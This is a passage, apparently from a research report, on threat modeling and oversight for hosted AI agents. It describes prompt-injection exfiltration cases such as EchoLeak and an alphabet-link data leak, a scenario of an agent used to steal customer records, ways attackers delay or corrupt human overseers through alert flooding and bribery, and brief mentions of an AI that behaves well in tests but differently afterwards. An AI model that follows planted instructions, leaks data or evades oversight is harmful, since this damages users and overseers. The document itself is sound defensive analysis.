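Schneider makes a better case against STRIDE, or at least against the way analysts usually apply it. An office assistant might read email, retrieve documents, make plans and call tools. If the mailbox requires a login, a filter checks the retrieved documents, and every tool has a list of permitted uses, each component passes when examined separately. Yet EchoLeak, a critical vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot that needed no click from the victim, let an attacker lead such a system through a series of legitimate steps until it gave data away. Schneider thinks STRIDE's six questions would reveal the attack if analysts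 asked them about the whole path.

This would extend STRIDE rather than replace it, and other evidence supports that approach. *MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) says that STRIDE, ATT&CK and ATLAS do not natively capture attacks on a model's reasoning. But the platform it describes uses a list of 38 threats to agents that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, and every one has a main STRIDE category. This mostly shows that the categories are broad enough, because it is easier to categorize a known threat than to find it.

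The weak point seems to be checking one component at a time. Hernan and colleagues conceded that, for ordinary software, they could not show that individually safe components stay safe when combined, and that threats often appear only when systems are joined. Agents make the problem more pressing because they choose which tools to chain together while they run, so the designer cannot draw every connection in advance.

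The developer can ask the same six questions at each step of a path, assuming that the attacker already has whatever the previous steps provided. The question about privilege needs particular care because, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised. For example, the hosted agent may have the customer's permission to send mail, but not to send a message that a stranger asked for.

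### Permissions that are dangerous together

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described three permissions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. Because models cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions in the material they read, an attacker can plant instructions to fetch the data and send it out. One of Willison's examples is a connector for GitHub, a code-sharing site, which supplied all three permissions by itself because it could read public messages, open private projects and publish changes.

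In an attack tree, the trifecta is an AND with three branches, and taking away any one of them prevents the theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect planted instructions, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
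- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. The hosted agent has all three as soon as a customer connects a mail account. The developer could let it write only to trusted recipients, or run its web browsing in a separate session without the customer's data. Relying on approval would be riskier, because the paid testers in Anthropic's study rarely refused a dangerous command.

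The tool access driver does not capture this kind of danger. An agent that fills in web forms from an empty browser and one that can also read the customer's mail are both at the level "acting on outside systems", but only the second can leak the mail. Because all three permissions fall under one driver, even a set of configurations that covered every triple of levels would not separate these two agents. The developer should record the three permissions in each attack path.

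Developers can also easily overlook a route by which data can leave a system. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a flaw that a researcher found in Anthropic's Claude in 2026. Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. The researcher built a site with links for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude revealed the user's name, city and employer through the links it followed. Anthropic fixed the flaw by no longer letting Claude follow links on pages it had opened. A tool that seems only to read can also send information, so if an agent can choose which addresses to open, the developer should rate its tool access at the top level.

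An agent can do harm with only two of the three permissions. In a discussion of *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change things as safe. A hijacked agent without access to private data could still delete files or send abuse to strangers. Meta's rule also does not protect against malicious customers, because an account holder's instructions count as trusted. Meta lists attackers who use agents to become more capable among the threats the rule does not cover.

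Better models may make the separation less necessary. According to Willison, an outside firm tested Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, with 72 scenarios involving planted instructions, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But attempts at the same scenario probably have similar results, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises that limit to about 4%. Neither figure applies to an attacker who studies the check and invents a new attack. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and still preferred to keep dangerous tools and data away from agents. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode similarly restricts what ChatGPT can send out, although planted instructions can still affect its answers.

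### Two-way grids in recent benchmarks

Flat lists of threats often mix how an attack gets in with what it does. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *AgentCanary*, using a grid of five entry points and seven kinds of impact. They wrote 496 tasks, each with one entry point and one impact, and ran agents on them with working tools in a sealed environment. This let them check, for example, whether a file was actually gone instead of relying on the agent's report.

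The share of tasks that ended in an unsafe outcome depended heavily on the point of entry. Averaged over twelve models, it was 9% for instructions planted in outside content, 42% for contaminated memory and 62% for poisoned skills (add-ons that contain hidden malicious code). The developer's grid labels the agent "hijacked" whenever a third party's instructions are in any of these places, so the attack path has to include how the instructions arrived.

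These percentages can't be used to rank whole attacks, because the memory tasks began with the memory already contaminated. If a stranger could contaminate an agent's memory in one attempt out of ten, the whole path would succeed about 4% of the time (0.1 × 0.42), which is less than the 9% for outside content. One of the twelve models, Claude Opus 4.6, also graded every run, including its own, and came first. Li and colleagues had chosen it as the judge because it agreed best with people in a small trial.

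A second grid, MCPSecBench, combines four attack surfaces with 17 categories of attack, according to Shen and colleagues. It divides the attacks more finely but has no separate axis for harm. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested agents that control a robot arm and classified 36 tasks by two features. The first was the source of the risk, which could be an unaware user, a malicious user or a planted instruction. The second was whether the request alone reveals the danger or the agent has to look at its surroundings. For example, an agent asked to switch on a cooker has to check the pot on it, because the request is dangerous only if the pot is empty.

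The second feature also matters for misuse, because a request to test a company's network does not show whether the company has agreed to it. In the robot tests, planted instructions succeeded 82 to 91% of the time, even with GPT-6 Astra. Because results differ as widely as 0, 9 and 91%, the developer should test its own agent rather than use a rate from a benchmark.

None of these grids has an axis for oversight or for the defences of an outside target. The developer's grid has both, but it has no axis for the point of entry or the kind of harm, so whoever writes the scenario has to specify them.

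### One scenario written out

One example is the configuration "malicious, outside systems, after hours or days, ordinary". Its scenario assumes a model that can, without help, break into a network with ordinary defenses, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in AISI's tests.

The actor is a small criminal group with little technical skill. It wants to copy a retailer's customer records and demand money for not publishing them. The group has written simple software that gives the agent one task after another and passes on the results, so nobody has to direct each step.

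| Time | What happens | Who could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| A week before | The group opens an account as a security firm | The developer, by asking for proof of a client's permission |
| 0:00 | The agent examines the retailer's systems, and the developer's software raises an alert | The developer, if somebody reads the alert |
| 1:00 | The agent gets into the network with an employee's stolen password | The developer; the retailer has nobody watching for intruders |
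| 2:00 | The agent finds the customer records | The developer |
| 3:00 | The agent copies the records to a server that the group controls | Nobody, because the copies are out of reach |
| Next day | The developer's staff read the alert and close the account | The developer, but only to protect the next victim |

The retailer has to pay to investigate the theft and inform its customers, and it may also pay the group. The customers face a risk of fraud that nobody can undo. Two safeguards failed. The developer accepted the false identity, and the software raised the alert on time but the developer's staff read it a day late.

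Staff who read the alert at 0:30 might hesitate to close the account, because the activity could still be a genuine security test. Asking for the client's permission beforehand would make that decision easier. The configuration lacks this safeguard, and the gap becomes visible only once the steps are written out.

### Oversight as a race

The developer's staff and the agent are in a race, which starts when the agent first does something that could raise an alert. Let t be the time the agent needs to do the harm and m the mean time until somebody notices and stops it. If the time to detection has an exponential distribution, the chance that the harm comes first is

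P(harm first) = e^(−t/m)

In the scenario, t is three hours. With a mean detection time of 30 minutes, the harm comes before detection in e^(−6), or about 0.25%, of cases. With a mean of 24 hours, it does so in e^(−0.125), or about 88%. These figures replace the invented 0.9 in the attack tree for copying the records in time. The whole attack then succeeds in about 0.05% of attempts with the faster oversight and about 18% with the slower.

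The formula rests on several assumptions. Detection is equally likely at every moment, so an alert that has waited for two hours is no more likely to be read in the next minute than a new one. Somebody notices every attack eventually, and noticing it stops it at once. The attack always takes exactly three hours and does all its damage at the end. Changing these one at a time gives different results:

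| Assumption | Mean of 30 minutes | Mean of 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.25% | 88% |
| The attack's duration is also exponential, with a mean of three hours | 14% | 89% |
| Closing the account takes two hours after detection | 14% | 96% |
| One attack in ten is never noticed | 10% | 89% |

Under every assumption, an attack usually finishes before slow oversight can stop it. A fixed daily review gives almost the same result, since an attack that starts at a random time has a 21 in 24 chance of finishing before the next review. The figure of 0.25% for fast oversight is much less reliable. Each of the three changes makes it at least 40 times as large, because even a small share of very quick or unnoticed attacks accounts for most of the successes. A developer that has already reduced its average response time to half an hour would probably gain more by finding the attacks it misses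 than by answering its alerts faster.

In the basic formula, the chance of harm depends only on the ratio of t to m. To keep it below 5%, m has to be less than about a third of t, so a three-hour attack requires a mean response time of under an hour. If better models reduced the attack to ten minutes, 72% of attacks would succeed against a mean response time of 30 minutes.

Attackers can also change m. By spreading the work over many accounts and several days, they may raise fewer alerts. This slows the attack but still improves their chances if the time to detection grows by a larger factor than the time they need.

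## Finding failures of oversight: methods from safety engineering

Modeling an attack as a race between the agent and the developer's staff reduces oversight to one number, the mean time until somebody notices the attack and stops it. That number doesn't show why an alert stays unread until the next day, or whether closing the account would stop the attack. Safety engineers have long looked for such failures in chemical plants and aircraft. One of their methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), deals mainly with how people and software lose control of a process.

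### Components, events and deviations

Older methods of hazard analysis start from different points. The developer could try them on the alerts its monitoring software sends to the staff on duty.

Failure mode and effects analysis starts from a component. The analyst lists the ways it can fail and follows the effects through the rest of the system. For example, if the monitoring software crashed, an attack would raise no alert. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes, joining them with AND and OR as in an attack tree. If the event is the agent copying a company's records before anyone stops it, the causes might be that the software raises no alert, nobody reads the alert, or the person who reads it does nothing.

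A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what the designers intend each part of the system to do. A team applies guide words to that intention and asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow. Suppose the developer intends every alert to reach the staff on duty within ten minutes:

- No: the alert never arrives.
- More: thousands of alerts arrive at once.
- Late: the alert arrives the next morning.
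- Other than: the alert goes to the billing department.

Engineers developed HAZOP for chemical plants and later extended it to software and complex operations. Rausand (2005) notes that the study should come early enough to influence the design but needs a rather complete design to work on. The guide words make the team consider deviations that it might have skipped. But some of the weaknesses of the workshop remain, because the team, according to the consultancy Primatech, still brainstorms the causes of each deviation.

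Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, object that all these methods treat an accident as a chain of failures or deviations. One of their counterexamples is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed although no part had broken. Its software had to switch off the descent engines on touchdown. The sensors on the lander's legs normally gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. The software treated these signals as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, traces the crash from false feedback to a wrong belief and then to an unsafe command.

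The scenario of the stolen customer records is similar. The software raised its alert on time, and the staff may have read it at the time scheduled in their rota. A list of broken components would then be empty, even though the records were stolen. HAZOP could still have caught this problem with the guide word "late", so the older methods may be less limited than Leveson and Thomas suggest. STPA does more to trace why the people in charge acted late.

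### Losses, hazards and who controls what

The analyst starts STPA by naming the losses to prevent. The developer might choose three:

- L1: People outside the service lose money, data or the use of their systems.
- L2: Customers lose their own money or files.
- L3: Honest customers lose access to an agent that they depend on.

A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions outside it. It has to be something that the designers can influence. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant, whose engineers can't control the wind but can control the release of radioactive material. Likewise, a retailer's weak passwords are not a hazard in this sense, because the developer has no say over them. These are:

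- H1: The agent acts on a system without its owner's permission (leads to L1).
- H2: The agent follows instructions from someone other than its customer (L1 and L2).
- H3: The agent stops while an honest customer needs it (L3).

The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. Each controller gives commands, known as control actions, and receives feedback. It also has a model of what it controls and a way of choosing commands. For people, these are their understanding of the situation and the procedures they follow.

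| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff on duty | Customers' accounts | Suspend, restore | Alerts, complaints and appeals |
| A reviewer at the customer's company | The agent's actions | Approve, refuse | The agent's account of what it is about to do |
| The customer | The agent | Give instructions, grant permissions | The agent's results |
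| The agent | Files, accounts and outside systems | Use tools | Whatever the tools return |

In this diagram, the customer counts as controlling the agent even if a stranger has hijacked it, because control here does not imply obedience. The analyst looks for reasons a command might have no effect.

### Eight unsafe control actions

A control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller doesn't give it, gives it wrongly, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or keeps it up too long. An analyst also has to specify the context that makes the action unsafe. For example, suspending an account whose agent is breaking into a company is right unless the company has hired the account holder to test its defences.

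The table applies the four ways to suspending an account and approving an action. The last column shows whether the grid's four drivers can express each problem.

| Type | Unsafe control action | A possible cause | Do the drivers express it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension not given | Staff leave an account open while its agent breaks into a company | The alert goes to someone without authority to suspend accounts | Partly: latency is "never", but the cause is missing |
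| Suspension given wrongly | Staff suspend a security firm that has its client's permission for a test | The firm sent its proof of permission to the sales team | No |
| Suspension too late | Staff suspend an account after its agent has copied a company's records | The alert waits in a queue overnight | Yes: latency is "after hours or days" |
| Suspension stopped too soon | Staff restore an account while a planted instruction is still in the customer's mailbox | The person who handles appeals can't see the original alert | No |
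| Approval not given | A reviewer leaves a repair unapproved while the company's website is down | The reviewer is on holiday and has no deputy | No |
| Approval given wrongly | A reviewer approves an email that sends the company's files to a stranger | The reviewer sees the agent's summary but not the attachments | No |
| Approval too early | A reviewer approves a program whose contents change before the agent runs it | The approval covers the program's name, not its contents | No |
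| Approval kept up too long | Permission to send mail for one task stays in force for the next | Nobody set an end date | Yes: approval no longer comes before each action |

The drivers fully express only two of the eight. They assign the same level, "never", to a company with no monitoring and a company whose alerts go to someone without authority. The first company has to build a monitoring system, while the second only has to change who may suspend an account.

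Three of the rows describe harm to honest customers, either from too much oversight or from oversight that is absent when they need it. These are the suspended security firm, the unapproved repair and, if the agent repeats the damage, the account that staff restored too soon. The grid's drivers leave out harm from safeguards because they were meant to describe attacks and accidents. The omission matters because a developer who responds to every missed attack by suspending accounts more readily will also suspend more honest security firms.

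Leveson and Thomas say the four ways are provably complete. This completeness is again relative to a description, because it covers only the control actions in the diagram. If the developer forgot to include that a customer's administrator can also switch the agent off, the analysis would cover none of the administrator's mistakes.

### Tracing the causes

The analyst finally works out how each unsafe control action could come about. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, presents a formal procedure for this, partly because beginners get stuck here and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, summarise a version of it as four questions. For the suspension of an account, they become:

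- Why might staff with correct information act wrongly? They may need a manager's consent, and the manager is asleep.
- Why might their information be wrong or late? The alert may be in a queue behind hundreds of false alarms.
- Why might a correct suspension not take effect? The attacker may have an access key that still works after the account closes.
- Why might the harm continue after the suspension takes effect? The agent may have started a program on the victim's network that runs without it.

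The old key can still work, or the program can keep running, even if the staff did everything right and on time. Both cases would count as successes in the race calculation, which was based on the assumption that an attack stops as soon as it is noticed. The developer can check for them before release by suspending a test account mid-task and seeing what continues.

Each answer can become a requirement, such as "suspending an account cancels every key issued to it". *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes combining STPA with information flow control, which restricts where data may go. For example, a rule could stop the contents of a customer's mailbox from being sent to an unknown address, whatever the model outputs. The rule would also block such an email if a reviewer approved it by mistake, provided the reviewer can't override the rule.

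### Two studies of frontier AI

Two recent studies applied STPA, which is based on a theory of accidents called STAMP, to the loss of control over advanced AI systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, December 2025) examines how AI could cause trouble at each part of a simple control loop. Some of its examples involve an AI with its own goals, which might behave well in tests but differently afterwards, or reject a command by claiming that the sender is an impostor.

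Other answers also apply to a malicious customer using an obedient agent. People may know they should switch a system off but fail to do so because they depend on it. They may relax the rules after avoiding accidents only by luck. They may also underestimate what the system can do. For example, the developer's staff might hesitate to suspend their largest customer, or treat an alert as less urgent because last year's agent would have needed a day to do any damage.

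Barrett and colleagues covered only one kind of control loop, in which people control a system that contains AI, and only while that system is operating. They left out management and regulation, interactions among several agents, and malevolent people. They tried their list of causes on an invented intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chats, and found the list straightforward to use. They didn't compare it with lists from other methods or claim it was the best available.

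The June 2026 study by Carlucci and colleagues is closer to a real product. It examines a coding agent that an AI company uses internally, which they reconstructed from public documents. They named six losses and eight hazards. One hazard is that the agent works faster than people can detect and stop it. With three controllers and seven control actions, they found 22 unsafe control actions. The one they discuss most is a shutdown command that comes after the agent has produced something harmful. The people in charge may have had to follow a slow procedure, or they may have received the warning late.

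Where the public documents gave a figure for monitoring latency, a person could review a suspicious session about 30 minutes after it ended. Some sessions last a day, so a harmful action near the start could go unseen for more than 24 hours. The developer should therefore measure latency from the action. If it measures from the end of the session or the arrival of the alert, it may choose "within minutes" when the correct answer is "after hours or days".

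Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method to look for gaps in AI companies' published safety rules. The rules specified who could temporarily expand a model's use before a full audit, but not who could restrict it, even though they mentioned a power to pause or restrict models. Companies may have assigned this power internally without publishing it. If they haven't, an alert could plausibly reach someone without the authority to act on it.

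A third method in the study deals with safeguards that work as designed but weaken through ordinary use. For example, code reviewers who read the agent's explanation along with its code may check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently. The table's reviewer who sees only a summary has a similar problem, but this one could occur even if the reviewer had every attachment.

The study demonstrates STPA rather than assessing risk. Carlucci and colleagues had no internal data to confirm that any of these problems occur, and they expected other analysts to draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They chose STPA because loss of control has no established sequence of steps and no record of catastrophes from which to estimate probabilities. The case for STPA is weaker for cyber misuse, which has ATT&CK and a long history of attacks, although neither shows why the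 developer's own staff would act too late.

### Adding an adversary

STPA can include an adversary without much change. Wherever the analyst looks for causes, Leveson and Thomas also ask how somebody could produce the same result on purpose. An adversary might introduce a flaw into the rules for choosing commands, or forge, alter, block or read the feedback and the commands. In their aircraft example, the automatic brakes may not come on after landing because the reported wheel speed is too low, and an adversary may have falsified that speed.

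*STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024) describes several security variants of STPA. Young and Leveson introduced STPA-Sec in 2013, and others have since combined STPA with STRIDE's six questions. For beginners, Berger recommends a variant in which the analyst labels each cause as accidental or intentional. If the developer's alerts wait in a queue because two employees are ill, the cause is accidental and more staff may solve the problem. If an attacker fills the queue with junk alerts, the developer also needs a way to recognise them.

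In these variants, the adversary mostly interferes with a system from outside. In the espionage campaign, the adversaries were customers, so they were already part of the control structure and gave commands through the normal channel. The developer should therefore analyse the customer like any other controller. "The customer tells the agent to test a network without its owner's permission" becomes an unsafe control action, and the team can ask what feedback would have let the staff recognise it.

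### The overseer as a target

Attackers can also go after the people who do the overseeing. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, treated human oversight as if it were a computer application and applied STRIDE to it. Most of them work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. They listed what an attacker might want to damage, including four things that overseers need to be effective:

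- Overseers need to understand what the AI system is doing. An attacker can take away that understanding by disabling the software they use to follow it.
- They need the power to intervene. An attacker can flood their network so that no command gets through.
- They need control over their own actions. An attacker can threaten them, or steal their login details and act in their name.
- They need the right intentions. An attacker can bribe them.

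Ditz and colleagues warn that overseers who help an attacker can hide it if they are able to alter the logs. For the hosted agent, a bribed employee might restore a criminal group's account and delete the record. The latency driver would still have the value "within minutes", because the staff receive the alert in time and have the authority to act on it. Requiring a second person to restore an account, and keeping the logs where neither person can change them, would make bribery harder.

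An attacker can slow the staff down without corrupting anyone, by triggering false alerts from other accounts. Suppose the staff can read 20 alerts an hour and normally receive 10. If the attacker triggers 30 more an hour, the backlog grows by 20 alerts an hour. After three hours it contains 60 alerts, and a new one has to wait three hours to be read, which is exactly as long as the agent in the stolen-records scenario needed. Reading the most serious alerts first would help, as long as the attacker can't make the false ones look equally serious.

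In this example, a malicious user changes the oversight latency. The two drivers are still separate conditions, but the developer should not assume that latency during an attack will be the same as in an ordinary week. It could test this by sending its staff a large batch of harmless alerts with a serious one among them and measuring how long they take to find it.

Ditz and colleagues analysed oversight in general, not in a particular system, and they describe their lists as a starting point. They do not estimate how often attackers bribe or threaten overseers, so their lists can help readers look for failures of oversight but not decide how much to spend on each safeguard.

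### What STPA needs and what it produces

STPA identifies causes that the grid can't express, mostly to do with feedback, authority and how people divide their work, but it leaves out conditions that the grid includes. It is a worst-case method, so the analyst assumes that the target is weak and that other safeguards may fail. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to drop an unsafe control action just because a safeguard exists. This keeps analysts from being reassured too early, but it also means that they can't use STPA to tell a scenario that works only against weak targets from one that works against hardened ones.

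It also requires a known control structure. The developer knows its own staff and software well enough to draw them, but each customer's company will organise its reviewers differently, and attackers may build orchestration software that the developer never sees. The agent itself may have no separate parts to draw. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *RL-STPA* with a drone that had learned to fly by trial and error. They divided the flight into phases and tested the drone under disturbances such as wind and faulty sensors, instead of tracing causes through a diagram. The developer can use a diagram to analyse its staff, but it has to test the agent in a similar way.

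STPA can produce very long lists. Carlucci and colleagues derived about 250 loss scenarios from 22 unsafe control actions, or roughly 11 from each, and grouped the scenarios into 35 general types. At that rate, the eight unsafe control actions in the table would lead to about 90 scenarios. Berger reports that detailed diagrams can yield hundreds or thousands of results and that STPA has no procedure for ranking them. Scoring them by severity and other criteria can help, but in Berger's experience this mostly shifts the work from writing scenarios to estimating scores.

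Carlucci and colleagues had one language model write the scenarios and a separate instance group them, and they caution that this may have affected which scenarios they considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that are themselves used for hazard analysis. The hazards include unlogged model calls, reports issued with unresolved errors, and system descriptions altered to steer the analysis. A developer that uses such a tool should protect the description of its safeguards, because an attacker could use it even without altering it.

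Taking the contexts from the grid can keep the list manageable. Of the sixteen configurations in the covering set, numbers 1 to 4 require approval before each action, and numbers 5 to 12 leave time for an attack before anyone suspends the account. Each control action can be unsafe in four ways, so checking approval in the first group and suspension in the second takes 4 × 4 + 8 × 4 = 48 questions, which a team could probably answer in a few days. In configuration 3, for example, a stranger has hijacked an agent that can act on outside systems, and a reviewer approves each action. The grid doesn't show how the attack could succeed. Under "approval given wrongly", the team could record that the reviewer may read a harmless summary and approve the email that sends the files away.

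The developer had kept the benign configurations only for comparison, but they now include threats too. In configuration 5, an honest customer uses an agent that reads outside content, and staff can stop the agent within minutes. A competitor could file false complaints to get the customer suspended, and this would work better the faster staff act on complaints.

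## Whether structured methods find more than brainstorming

The grid, the attack trees and the control diagram would probably take the developer's team several weeks, compared with a day for an open discussion. The extra time is worthwhile only if the methods find threats that the discussion would miss. A good test would give similar teams the same system and the same number of hours, but have only some of them use a structured method. Judges would count the valid threats without knowing which team had written them. Psychologists and software engineers have run similar experiments, but each covers only part of the question.

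### A list with branches missing

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they first published in 1978. They showed college students a fault tree of the reasons a car might fail to start. One group saw the full tree, which had six named branches, such as battery, fuel and ignition problems, and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees missing three of the six named branches. Each group estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The researchers warned the students in the instructions that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

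Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "other" and a combined 39% under the starting system, the ignition and mischief. A group that did not see those three branches should therefore have put 46.8% under "other", but it put only about 16% there. The remaining 31 points or so went to the three branches it did see, whose combined share rose from 53% to about 84%.

A second study gave the same result, and people with a shortened tree also thought that starting failures of any kind were less likely. Professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students.

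This is a problem for Kaplan and Garrick's extra category for unlisted scenarios. If the developer shows reviewers the four drivers and asks how many incidents will depend on something else, they will probably guess too low. A short list of threats may also make the agent as a whole look safer than a long list would. But the full tree led students to consider causes that other students largely ignored, which is a good reason to have a list.

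The experiment has two limits. Slovic and colleagues compared the groups with each other, not with records of real breakdowns. Naming a cause may lead people to exaggerate it, so the students with the full tree may have been wrong too. The students also only had to divide failures among branches, which is easier than thinking of the causes.

### Why people do not notice the gaps

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for the error. People may find it hard to think of the missing causes (availability), they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). The remedy depends on the explanation. If reviewers trust the list too much, the developer can tell them that it is a rough draft. If they can't think of what is missing, a warning will do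 little and they need prompts, such as a catalogue of past attacks. The warning in the original experiment did not prevent the error, which is some evidence that credibility is not the whole explanation.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports four further experiments. In the first, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, but they still did not fully allow for the missing branches. In the second, people who came up with more causes of failure gave "other" a smaller share than those who came up with fewer. Finding many causes was harder, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that "other" causes were rare. The last two experiments suggest that people with less knowledge rely on this feeling of difficulty, while people with more knowledge rely on the causes they recall.

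Suppose the developer asks its team to name ten threats that the grid leaves out, and the team can think of only four. The team might conclude that the grid is nearly complete, even though it has just found four gaps. New employees are probably more likely to make this mistake than experienced security analysts.

### What people miss without a list

*Decision Making*, Fischhoff's review of research on how people make decisions, reports that people who generate options by themselves often miss some that should be obvious and do not notice how much they have missed. Fischhoff cites two studies for this, one of them the car experiment, so the conclusion is less well supported than it sounds.

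According to the same review, errors of judgement like these generally persist even when researchers raise the stakes, clarify the instructions or recruit better-educated people. The few studies of experts working in their own field suggest that they think like everyone else unless they have had prompt and unambiguous feedback. The developer's team will have had little such feedback before release, because nobody has attacked the agent yet. Working in a group can help or hurt, depending on how carefully members check one another and how independent their views are.

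Some evidence also suggests that people tend to think first of the threats they see in the news. Slovic and colleagues compared coverage in two American newspapers with national death statistics. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. People's estimates of how often each cause kills correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths the papers reported. Newspapers may also cover what readers already worry about, so the correlation doesn't prove that coverage distorted the estimates. Still, a team that has read about the 2025 espionage campaign will probably think of break-ins long before it thinks of a competitor who files false complaints to get a customer suspended.

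### What students found with STRIDE

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how many threats people find and miss when they use STRIDE, which sorts threats into six kinds, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*. Over two years, 41 master's students in ten teams analysed an online publishing system for newspapers. The students had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who had at most two hours. Each team diagrammed all or part of the system, then worked through a catalogue that divides the six kinds into specific threats. Two security experts checked the results.

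| | Average of ten teams | Team with the most correct threats | Team with the fewest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 21.1 | 53 | 8 |
| Incorrect threats | 4.9 | 15 | 7 |
| Missed threats | 38.7 | 2 | 52 |

Two ratios summarise such results:

precision = correct threats ÷ all threats the team reported

recall = correct threats ÷ (correct threats + missed threats)

The teams' average precision was 0.81 and their average recall was 0.36, so most of what they reported was right, but they missed almost two thirds of what they could have found. Without the best team, average recall falls to 0.29.

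Each team spent about 25 hours, and a correct threat took 33 minutes to find, not counting the time to write it up. Teams that spent longer did not find more. The students rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and did not seem to realise how many threats they had missed. The teams that found it harder to identify threats tended to identify more of them (a correlation of 0.81), perhaps because they better understood what the task required.

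In the third year, four new teams analysed a version of the system with logins and access controls. Their precision was 0.76 and their recall 0.31, so the first result was probably not limited to a system without defences.

To calculate recall, Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as missed if an entry in the STRIDE catalogue applied to the system and the team gave no example of it. The students had that catalogue in front of them, so recall measures how well they worked through a list rather than what share of all real threats they found. A threat also had to match an entry in the catalogue to count as correct. If a team had thought of a real threat that the catalogue lacked, the experts would have had to mark it as a mistake.

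No team worked without STRIDE, so the main results can't show whether it finds more than an open discussion. A hint comes from the third year, when the four teams wrote security requirements for logins and access both before and after using STRIDE. Before using it, every team assumed that users would log in somehow, although the assignment explicitly asked about this. Afterwards, the teams required passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious logins, and considered how customers could tell the real site from a fake one.

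This may overstate the benefit, because the teams were looking at the system for a second time and knew it much better. Scandariato and colleagues call these observations preliminary. They also noticed that some of the later requirements focused too much on technical detail. For example, they referred to data stores rather than the information the stores held.

One observation suggests a cheap improvement. Scandariato and colleagues looked at the two kinds of threat that teams missed most often, and found no particular threat that the teams kept forgetting. Different teams apparently missed different things, so their lists would be more complete if someone combined them. If each team had a 29% chance of finding any given threat, independently of the others, three teams together would find

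1 − (1 − 0.29)³ = 64%

of the threats. The real gain would be smaller, because some threats are hard for everybody. Even so, if the developer has six people for the job, three pairs working separately will probably find more than all six in one room.

### Comparisons between methods

Scandariato and colleagues also describe experiments comparing methods. In one, by Opdahl and Sindre, 63 students used attack trees and misuse cases. To write misuse cases, people take each function that a system offers its users and imagine how somebody could use it to do harm. Attack trees seemed to produce more threats, but Opdahl and Sindre did not assess whether the threats were correct or relevant. The difference may partly come from the format, since a tree encourages people to write down every step separately. Both methods also rely on brainstorming for their content, so the experiment compares two ways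 of organising a discussion.

Other researchers found even smaller differences:

| Comparison | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse cases and a diagram for attacks that deceive people in business processes | 75 students | No significant difference, except that students found the diagram easier to use |
| Misuse cases and a version that adds a map of the system | 33 students | No difference in the number of threats; significantly more countermeasures with the map |
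| Two libraries of reusable misuse cases, one of them organised by STRIDE's categories | 7 professionals | No difference in the number or type of threats |

The third comparison is weak evidence either way, because seven people are enough to detect only a very large difference. The second is more useful to the developer, which ultimately wants safeguards and would benefit from a method that suggests more of them.

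In an industrial case study, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, compared a technique that considers risk from the start with one that leaves it until last. The risk-first group found twice as many high-priority threats, wrote detailed attack scenarios and discussed at length whether the attacks were feasible. The risk-last group found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. Tuma and colleagues found no difference in how productively the groups discovered high-priority threats, presumably because the risk-first group also took longer.

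A simple count of threats would hide this difference, and could even favour the group that found fewer serious ones. If the developer is short of time, this result is some reason to start with the configurations in which an attacker could do the most damage and leave the benign ones until last.

### Threats written by a language model

A language model can write far more threats than any workshop, so the number it produces means little by itself. Grofsky (2025) built AegisShield, a tool that uses a language model to write threats with STRIDE and match them to techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue. The evaluation compared more than 8,000 threats from the tool with 243 expert-written threats from 15 published case studies.

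Grofsky tested three hypotheses. The first was that the tool reduces complexity, which Grofsky measured with readability scores, and the tool's threats were simpler to read. The results also supported the second hypothesis, that the tool's threats resemble the experts' in meaning. The third concerned matching the threats to ATT&CK, which succeeded for 85.4% of them.

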